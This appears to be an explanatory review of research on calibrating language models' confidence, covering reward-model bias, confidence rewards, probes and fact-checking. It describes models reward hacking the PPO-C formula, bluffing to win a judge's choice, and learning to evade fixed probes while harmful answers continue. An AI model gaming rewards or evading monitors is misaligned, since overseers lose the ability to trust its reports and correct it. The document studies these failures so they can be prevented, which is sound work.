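Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning and RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. It measured a model's confidence in each option as the probability the model assigned to it. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after post-training, while accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Adding the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's, raised ECE further to 0.22.

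The researchers then showed each model a possible answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The answers were identical, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap. Developers can partly correct this bias with little effort by putting a model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence, which lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26.

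The study doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning before it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the two stages separately in LLaMA 7B, an early open model, and found that fine-tuning on instructions harmed calibration while RLHF left it roughly unchanged. The harm was greater when another model had written the fine-tuning data.

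Leng and colleagues report that RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. They made 24 comparisons, testing two models on six sets of questions with and without written reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose after ordinary RLHF in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, partly because the models became more accurate while staying highly confident. In another run, some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the biased reward model could reward high numbers directly. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this raised ECE in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B and six of twelve for Mistral 7B. The evidence that reward models favour confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that this bias causes most of the overconfidence in finished chatbots.

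### Two repairs for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the reward without an answer key. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, and add an instruction asking for a confidence from 0 to 10.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence and one with a random low confidence.
3. Fine-tune an existing reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one.
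4. Use the corrected reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuning in step 3 makes this quantity small:

−log σ( r(better, high) − r(better, low) ) − log σ( r(worse, low) − r(worse, high) )

Neither term compares the better answer with the worse one, so the method relies on the original reward model's ability to tell them apart. As intended, retraining reduced the share of worse answers on which Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred high confidence from 94% to 38%, while it still preferred high confidence on 64% of the better answers. When the answers stated no confidence, it chose the better one about as often as before.

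PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. A program removes the stated confidence from the reply and has the reward model score the rest. It also keeps a running average of these scores, in which each new batch has a weight of 0.1. If *s* is the reply's score, *m* the running average and *q* the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the final reward is:

*s* + 2(*s* − *m*)(*q* − 0.5)

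If the running average score is 1, a good reply that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 20%. A poor reply that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward for replies that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below it.

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence *q*, so a model maximizes it by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one, and never has a reason to state a figure like 60%. At zero confidence, the formula reduces to the average reward *m*, whatever the reply's quality. A model that expects to score below average can therefore get the average reward by stating 0%, and small improvements to its answer earn it nothing. If a developer raised the multiplier from 2 to 3, a worse reply at zero confidence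 would earn more than a better one, which would encourage the model to hack the reward by stating 0% and answering badly.

PPO-M also gives little guidance about the middle of the confidence scale, because its training pairs contain only scores from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10. Both methods use a high reward score or a rater's preference as a proxy for correctness.

These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning, averaged over the six sets of questions:

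| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with requests for confidence, uncorrected reward | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both repairs lowered calibration error without reducing average accuracy, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed. But Llama's AUROC was no higher than with ordinary RLHF, and Mistral's was only slightly higher. The models mostly became less confident overall and got little better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, both models got only about one answer in ten right when they replied without reasoning, and their ECE was still about 0.8 after either repair.

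The researchers got better results by adding the PPO-M comparisons to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With written reasoning, Mistral's average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence comparisons, reached 0.24 and 0.61, so some of the improvement came from the extra training data.

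### Removing the bias inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers, averaged them over direct answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. If *h* is the list for a new answer and *p* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected list is:

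*h* − *α*(*p* · *h*)*p*

With *α* = 1, this removes everything along the hedging direction. The correction reduced the bias in all five models and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Afterwards, each model tended to prefer direct wording on questions where it ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording where it did not. This is close to what a confidence reward should do, although the preference depends on the reward model's knowledge rather than the language model's.

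A similar correction for stated confidence (low, medium or high) needed tuning for each model. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength, probably because the correction also removed useful information. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards for hedging, so the effect on a chatbot's tone is untested.

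Correcting one bias can also create another. Several newer reward models in the study had been trained not to favour long answers, and they tended to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models can write longer answers, with more hedges and qualifications, when they are unsure, so a penalty for length might unintentionally discourage hedging.

### When the reward model does not know the facts

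A reward model with no preference between confident and tentative answers can still give a false statement a high score because it lacks information about the subject. Kang and colleagues found that reward models score unfamiliar material the way unfamiliar examples were usually scored in their training. They argue that scoring a false statement too high does more harm than scoring a true one too low, because it trains the language model to make things up.

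In their experiments, the reward was 2 for a true statement and −3 for a false one. Suppose the reward model can't tell whether the statements in an obscure biography are true, and 90% of the unfamiliar statements in its training were true. If it predicts the average reward for these, it will give each new statement 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so the language model can increase its reward by adding made-up statements. If only 20% of the unfamiliar statements had been true, the prediction would be −2, and the language model would get a higher reward by leaving such statements out.

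Kang and colleagues used this to build what they call conservative reward models:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Have it write answers to many prompts.
3. Label the answers by how many true and false statements they contain.
4. Train a reward model, starting from the same pre-trained model, on the labelled answers.

It is important to use the same pre-trained model to write the training answers and to initialize the reward model. When the model writes about a subject outside its knowledge, most of its statements are false and get low labels. The reward model starts with the same gaps in knowledge, so most of the examples unfamiliar to it have low labels, and it learns to give unfamiliar material low scores. Answers from a more knowledgeable model would teach it to give unfamiliar material high scores, because they contain many true statements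 that are outside its knowledge.

The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B on biographies and on the plots of films and books. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. As subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the quality of the answers, while the conservative one did not. Language models trained with either reward wrote about the same number of true statements, but those trained with the conservative reward wrote far fewer false ones. A fine-tuned model with no reinforcement learning described a small yellow dog and its owner when asked about *Sam and Friends*. The model trained with the conservative reward wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets.

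This method still needs a person or an automated fact-checker to label the answers in step 3, though far fewer answers than if every reply were checked during reinforcement learning. It also rewards the model for leaving out doubtful statements, with no separate reward for including them with a hedge. A reader may therefore miss a statement that had a 50% chance of being right and would have been useful with "possibly" in front of it.

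Reward models could also estimate their own uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives a single score, while *RewardUQ* (2026) describes uncertainty-aware models that add an upper and a lower bound. A cautious developer could use the lower bound as the reward. But these bounds measure uncertainty about what raters would prefer. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hedged correct ones, a reward model can learn that preference with little uncertainty.

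### What a partly informed rater rewards

Raters usually know something about a subject without knowing the answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) uses game theory to work out what such a rater rewards when comparing two AI systems. In the model, the right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One system is given the right answer and the other isn't. A judge has an estimate that may be off by up to *e* in either direction, and she wants to choose the informed system. Each system's only objective is to be chosen.

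Suppose *e* is 0.25 and the judge's estimate is 0.2, so she knows the right answer lies between −0.05 and 0.45. If the systems answer 0.3 and 0.8, she can rule out 0.8. If they answer 0.1 and 0.4, both are plausible. If she tossed a coin in such cases, the uninformed system would do best to give answers near the middle of the scale, because those are more often plausible. Hörner and Onuchic compare this to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe.

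They prove that the judge does best in an equilibrium where she leans towards the more extreme of two plausible answers. The extra chance of being chosen makes up for the greater risk of giving an implausible answer, so the uninformed system no longer gains by playing safe. The informed system then does best to tell the truth. The uninformed one bluffs, giving each possible answer as often as it would occur among true answers. The bluff wins with probability:

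*e*/2 − *e*²/6

This is about 11% when *e* is 0.25 and 33% when *e* is 1. If the judge has to choose one of the two systems, no other rule or form of debate would let her identify the informed one more often.

Comparison can therefore reward a system for telling the truth when it knows the answer, even if the rater doesn't, but it doesn't teach a system to admit ignorance. Neither system in the model can say "I don't know", but if one did, a judge looking for the informed system would choose the other. An uninformed system would do better to bluff, since that sometimes wins. Hörner and Onuchic note that a judge who committed to a rule in advance, and who could decline to choose, could always find out which system was informed.

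The favourable half of the result depends on raters behaving as the theory requires. The game has other equilibria, including one where both systems' answers are meaningless and the judge picks at random. Real raters may also prefer the safe answer when two seem plausible. A chatbot in training is informed about some questions but not others, so the same comparisons could teach it to be truthful when it is informed and to bluff when it isn't.

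### Penalizing right answers for being unsure

Some developers want a reward model to penalize doubt. In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Ren and colleagues (2025) worried that small models sometimes reach a right answer by luck after poor reasoning, and that rewarding correctness then reinforces that reasoning. They built a reward model, C2RM, that treats a right answer as good only if the model that wrote it gives the same answer consistently.

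They collected answers to science, mathematics and logic questions from three language models. To measure confidence, they sampled more answers and counted an answer as certain if at least half of the samples agreed with it. In every training pair, the preferred answer was right and certain, and the rejected answer was wrong, uncertain or both.

The researchers then used C2RM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 46.8% to 53.1%. Training with an ordinary reward for correctness raised it to 49.9%, and using a reward model trained on correctness alone raised it to 48.6%. C2RM's advantage was less clear when the reward models were used only to pick the best of five existing answers. It averaged 47.6%, compared with 47.4% for the correctness-only version and 48.4% for a version trained on certainty alone. The researchers did not measure whether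 C2RM made the trained model's confidence better calibrated.

C2RM's aim is compatible with an honest tone when a model can become surer by reasoning better. If the model checks its algebra and then reaches the same right answer nine times in ten instead of four, a firmer tone is justified. The aims conflict when the model lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply. A model that sometimes answers Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan should say "I think it's Punta Gorda", but C2RM is trained to give low scores to right answers from models in this position. Because C2RM's only input is the text, it may learn to recognize doubt by its wording, as its developers suspect the certainty-only version did. A language model could then raise its score by deleting "I think" without becoming more accurate.

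C2RM's training pairs also never rank a tentative right answer above a wrong one, whereas Schulman's scheme always does. *ClaimDiff-RL* discourages doubt more narrowly, penalizing only hedges above an allowance. To get C2RM's benefits for reasoning, a developer could apply its score only to the reasoning and answer, and train the stated confidence with a separate reward, as DCPO does.

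## Finding a confidence signal where there is no answer key

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and a long reply usually mixes true statements with false ones. A reward model trained on human preferences can't reliably judge whether these replies are correct, because its scores depend partly on tone and on which facts it has learned. Researchers have tried four other ways to estimate whether an answer is right: measuring how often repeated answers agree, asking the model to judge its own answer, looking for signs of error in its internal activity, and checking each claim against documents. Errors in these estimates carry over into any confidence reward based on them.

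### Agreement between repeated answers

To measure agreement, a program samples several replies from the model to the same question, with some randomness in their wording, and groups them by meaning. A second language model compares each reply with the existing groups. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does, so "Punta Gorda" and "It's the town of Punta Gorda" count as the same answer.

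Suppose ten replies to the question about Toledo District name Punta Gorda six times, Belmopan three times and Dangriga once. The simplest confidence for an answer is its group's share of the replies, which is 0.6 for Punta Gorda. Another measure, semantic entropy, describes the whole spread:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy is 0 if all ten replies agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ. Taking exp(−entropy) converts it to a confidence of 1 for full agreement, 0.1 for ten different answers and 0.41 in this example. This confidence applies to the question as a whole, so a reply of "Belmopan" also gets 0.41.

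Rewarding agreement is risky. If training rewarded each reply for matching the others, "Punta Gorda" would get the highest reward and become more common until all ten replies agreed. The same would happen on questions where the most common answer is wrong, so agreement would be high on every question and would no longer help identify errors.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, avoid this by using an answer key during training. Their method is called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). If *Q* is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* is the share of the other replies that agree with it, the reward is:

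*Q* + *λ*[*Qa* + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *a*)]

Right replies earn more for agreeing with the others, and wrong replies earn more for disagreeing. The weight *λ* rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. With *λ* = 1, each "Punta Gorda" in the example earns 1.56, each "Belmopan" 0.78 and "Dangriga" 1. Training should therefore make right answers agree more and wrong ones vary more, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. The trained model can then answer questions that have no answer key, and a program can measure its confidence by sampling several replies and checking how far they agree.

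The researchers trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight replies to each, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Right, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, all four sets | AUROC, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 18.8% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
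| Correctness only | 30.8% | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 25.7% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 28.2% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CSR | 27.0% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

CSR also had the best averages on the other two models, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral was very small. The comparison is uneven because CSR derived confidence from sixteen replies per question, while RLCR and Rewarding Doubt each used a number the model stated with a single answer. Another model made 120 comparisons to sort each set of sixteen replies. Sorting by overlapping words instead hardly changed average ECE but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

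On hard questions, the reward can favor a wrong answer over a right one. At the final weight of 1.2, a reply that matches no other reply earns 1 if it is right and 1.2 if it is wrong. In a group of eight, the right answer has to appear three times before it earns more than a unique wrong one. This may partly explain why CSR got fewer HotpotQA questions right than training for correctness only. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness term, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions.

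Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. If its training text linked Belize strongly with Belmopan, the model might answer "Belmopan" ten times out of ten, and its measured confidence would be 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became more so. So agreement can reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors. All four types of error detector in the study struggled with self-consistent errors. But different models often repeat different mistakes, and adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection.

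### The model's judgement of its own answer

A method that needs less compute is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True" as the confidence. This takes only one more short reply and works for any kind of question. But the model checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so if it has learned the wrong capital for Toledo District, it will probably still give "True" a high probability.

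Using such judgements directly as a reward can make a model worse. In an early trial, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes and had Gemma grade the corrections. After training, Gemma hallucinated more. The paper attributes this to the model's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, but gives no figures for the trial and does not repeat it with the final method.

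Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use self-judgement more indirectly. Their aim is faithfulness, a match between stated confidence and internal uncertainty. Training works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer with a confidence after each sentence.
2. A program estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from its agreement with other sampled answers.
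3. The program calculates *F*, the share of sentences where the stated and internal confidences are close.
4. The model predicts this share without being told it. Call the prediction *P*.
5. If the answer's reward for faithfulness is above the group's average, the program multiplies the excess by 2 − (*P* − *F*)².

For example, if four of five sentences match, *F* is 0.8. A model that predicts 0.8 gets a multiplier of 2, while one that predicts 0.3 gets 1.75. So among faithful answers, training favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted well. Other parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration and format.

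The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and works, and tested on ten question sets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score in the table compares internal confidence with correctness.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
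| Llama 3.1 8B, with the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, with the multiplier | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both small models ended up more faithful than GPT-5, which scored 0.61 even with a prompt designed to raise its score. But the multiplier also gives faithfulness up to twice its usual weight, so some of the gain may come from the extra weight rather than from better self-judgement. For Llama, the multiplier improved faithfulness but made internal confidence a worse guide to correctness.

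This design avoids the simplest kind of circularity. A model can't raise its reward by predicting a high score for itself, because an inflated prediction lowers the multiplier. But the program checks the prediction against agreement between the model's own answers, so a model that always says "Belmopan" with 100% confidence counts as perfectly faithful. Only the rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this, and they need an answer key. The experiments therefore don't show that the method would work without one.

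The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues had each model estimate its faithfulness on every available question, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest estimates. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%, even though the reward still included correctness.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

A probe, as in the Rewarding Doubt experiments, reads confidence from a model's internal activity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, compared a probe with other confidence signals on the same questions. They then sent the model a message meant to talk it out of its answer and measured again. These are the calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of trivia and search questions:

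| Signal | TriviaQA, first answer | TriviaQA, after pushback | NQ, first answer | NQ, after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Self-judgement | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Probe | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on marked answers, including answers given after pushback. The other signals had no such training, and their ranking varied. On a set of science questions, agreement had the largest error on first answers, at 0.33, compared with 0.15 for stated confidence.

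Prasad and colleagues turned probes into a reward for long answers, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards:

1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million claims and checked them with web searches. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate the probability that a claim is false.
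3. When the second probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, a program asks the model to keep, correct or withdraw it.
4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the corrections and withdrawals. The score is the reward, with a maximum of 0.95 for a correction and 0.65 for a withdrawal.

Withdrawing a claim is a way of expressing doubt. In one case, the model cited a paper that doesn't exist, then wrote that it didn't know the paper and that the reader should check the citation. As in Schulman's ranking, a good correction gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance, which gets a higher reward than insisting on a false claim.

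The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model made fewer false claims even before any repairs, which accounted for 10 percentage points of the reduction. Another 35 came from inserting each repair while the model was still writing the answer, which made the text that followed more careful. The remaining 13 came from the repairs themselves. Without reinforcement learning, the same probes and inserted repairs reduced false claims by about 31%, so training accounted for a little under half of the total reduction. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the reduction did not come from saying less.

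Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web searches to grade every repair would have cost at least $344,064. This comparison excludes labelling the probes' training data, which would cost nearly $60,000 at the same price per search, although developers could reuse the labels in later training runs.

With repairs inserted, 85% of the probes' flags were on false claims, but the probes missed 44% of false claims. Of the false claims they caught, the trained model corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the rest. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so any consistent error it made would not show up in these results. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

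The reward also trained the model to give up true claims. Before training, the model kept 29–44% of the true claims that a probe wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, probably because keeping a claim never earned a reward, even when the claim was true. The full system wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. In one answer, the model wrote that it knew of no case called *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, and then contradicted itself whenever it mentioned the case. Similar breakdowns occurred in about 3% of answers.

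### Whether training degrades a probe

A model can raise a probe-based reward by giving better answers or by changing its internal activity so that the probe misjudges it. To guard against the second, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's internal activity then had no effect on the reward. This removed the most direct way to mislead the probes, but the trained model could still learn to write text that misled them.

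After training, the reward probes selected equally good repairs whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. When no repairs were inserted, the probes that flag false claims caught 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards, though training had not directly rewarded the model for avoiding flags. This is good evidence that 360 training steps did little damage, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change the result.

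*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier arrangement, in which probes run on the activity of the model being trained. One experiment penalized activity that the probes associated with harmful answers. When the probes stayed fixed, the model learned to evade them, and the penalty fell to zero while the harmful answers continued. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, although many replies became disrupted text.

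Updated probes also improved honesty, with no such breakdown in the text. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one probe per layer of the network, and to 0.75 with several, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. Newly trained probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Updating the probes needed no new labels, because the researchers ran the same labelled examples through the changed model each time.

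A developer could probably update probes for false claims in the same way, using a fixed set of checked answers. But even a perfect dishonesty probe would miss some false claims. If a model has learned that Belmopan is the capital of Toledo District, giving that answer is wrong but not dishonest, so the probe would not flag it.

### Checking each claim

Fact-checking relies less on the model's knowledge. A program splits a long answer into sentences or smaller claims, collects documents on the subject, and has a language model judge each one against the documents. A scoring rule can then use these judgements as an answer key to reward the confidence stated for each claim.

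The following example shows what a single overall score hides. Suppose a model makes five claims about Punta Gorda, and only the fourth is false. Models A, B and C write the same text but state different confidences:

| Claim | Verdict | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the capital of Toledo District | True | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Toledo is Belize's southernmost district | True | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
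| The town is on the coast | True | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Toledo borders Mexico | False | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Belize's official language is English | True | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average confidence | 80% true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

All three models have an average confidence of 0.80, and 80% of the claims are true, so all three would get a perfect score if the answer were scored as a whole. Scoring each claim distinguishes them. Model A expresses doubt about the false claim, Model B doesn't show the reader which claim to check, and Model C leads the reader to check a true one. Hedging every claim would also lower the reward, because most of the claims are true.

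Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A checker gave each sentence a factuality score *f* between 0 and 1, using Wikipedia pages or search results. If *c* is the stated confidence divided by ten, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of:

*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*)

This is the logarithmic rule, so the best confidence to state is *f*. The researchers used the formula in GRPO training. They also tried DPO, using pairs of versions of the same answer. The preferred version had the checker's scores after its sentences, and the rejected version had random scores.

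The table compares the trained models with LUQ, which estimates confidence from agreement between several long answers. The results are for Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations, and on biographies, which were not in the training data. Rank correlation measures how well the confidence scores order the sentences by factuality, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Brier, WildHallu | Rank correlation, WildHallu | Brier, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
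|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the original model | 0.108 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.060 | 0.63 | 0.101 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.063 | 0.62 | 0.092 | 0.67 |

The original model had a better Brier score than LUQ on WildHallu, although its confidences hardly distinguished true sentences from false ones. LoVeC did well on both measures and was about 20 times faster than LUQ, because it needs only one answer. Combining LoVeC with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average, so agreement between answers still added some information.

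The model could serve as its own checker. GRPO training used a copy of the model for this, and DPO worked almost as well with the model's own verdicts as with those of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is less circular than ordinary self-judgement because the checker could consult documents.

The confidence reward doesn't penalize false sentences as long as the model gives them low confidence, but Zhang and colleagues report that answers kept their length and accuracy after training. The confidences can still mislead a reader. A half-right sentence has a factuality score of 0.5, so the model should state a confidence of 5 out of 10, which looks the same as an even chance that the whole sentence is true. Splitting sentences into smaller claims reduces this ambiguity but requires more checking.

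Missing evidence is also a problem. If a checker counts a claim as false because a Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, the model learns to doubt true facts that the page leaves out. Marking such claims "undecided" avoids this but leaves them without a reward.

### How errors in the signal affect confidence

The four signals differ in what they cost, where they work and what kind of error they introduce:

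| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several replies per question, plus comparisons | Best for short answers, which are easy to compare | Full confidence in repeated mistakes |
| Self-judgement | One more short reply | Almost any question | Approves mistakes that come from gaps in knowledge |
| Probes | Many labelled examples first, then little per claim | Claims similar to the labelled ones | Missed errors, plus mistakes copied from the labels |
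| Fact-checking | Documents and a judgement for every claim | Claims that available documents can settle | Wrong or missing documents, and misreadings of them |

The effect of such errors on a confidence reward is easy to calculate. Suppose a checker accepts a share *s* of true claims and a share *e* of false ones. It will accept a claim that has probability *p* of being true with probability:

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

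Under a proper scoring rule, the model scores highest on average by stating this number instead of *p*. In the Gemma experiment without inserted repairs, the probes wrongly flagged about 3% of the claims that weren't false and missed 39% of the false ones. If a developer used those flags as an answer key, *s* would be about 0.97 and *e* about 0.39. The model would then score best by stating 68% confidence in a claim with an even chance of being true and 45% in one with a 10% chance. It would learn to be overconfident about doubtful claims even though the scoring rule was sound.

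A developer can estimate *s* and *e* from a hand-checked sample and correct a stated confidence *q* with the formula (*q* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*), but this works only if the checker's errors are random, and they usually cluster. If many websites repeat the same false claim, a fact-checker will accept it nearly every time, and if a model always answers "Belmopan", an agreement check will accept that answer even when it is wrong. For such claims, *e* is close to 1, so a correction based on the average error rate leaves the model far too confident.

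Prasad and colleagues suggest using a cheap probe for most claims and a more expensive checker only when the probe's confidence is low. This would save money, but claims that the probe misjudged with high confidence would never reach the checker. To find those errors, a developer would also have to run the checker on a random sample of the claims that the probe judged with high confidence.

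## Turning a probability into words readers understand

Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that Punta Gorda is the right answer. It can state the number, but most chatbot replies are prose, which expresses doubt with phrases like "probably", "I think" or "it's likely that". None of these phrases corresponds to a fixed probability. To reward a model for sounding as sure as it should, a training program has to estimate the probability readers will infer from a sentence, and the model has to learn to write sentences that convey the right probability.

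Psychologists have long asked people what probabilities they attach to such phrases. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several of these surveys into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers containing each phrase were right. These are some of the values for a set of science questions:

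| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The value of 0 for "likely" probably reflects a small number of examples, since the researchers fitted the table to a few hundred questions. The order of the phrases is more informative. GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", although people take "very likely" to be the surer phrase. On school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's hedges by the probabilities people attach to them gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. Using the fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

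A program can use a separate table for each model to convert its phrases into probabilities, but people can't be expected to learn one, so the model has to use phrases the way its readers do. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarizes recent research as showing that models hedge often, but that their hedges don't reliably track their certainty and can differ from what people expect.

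### Measuring how sure a sentence sounds

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. The decisiveness of a claim is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to its being true, judging only by the reply. The model's confidence in the claim is 1 minus the share of further sampled answers that contradict it. The faithfulness of a reply is then:

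1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average runs over all the claims in the reply. Suppose the model answers the question about Toledo District with Punta Gorda, and four of ten further samples name another town. Its confidence is 0.6. Using the average human readings from Duan and colleagues, and counting an unhedged claim as 1, four possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
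|---|---|---|
| "It's Punta Gorda." | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "It's almost certainly Punta Gorda." | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "I think it's Punta Gorda." | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| "It's a toss-up, but I'd say Punta Gorda." | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The measure penalizes both too much hedging and too little. In practice, a language model estimates the decisiveness. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra, whose ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people read the same phrases.

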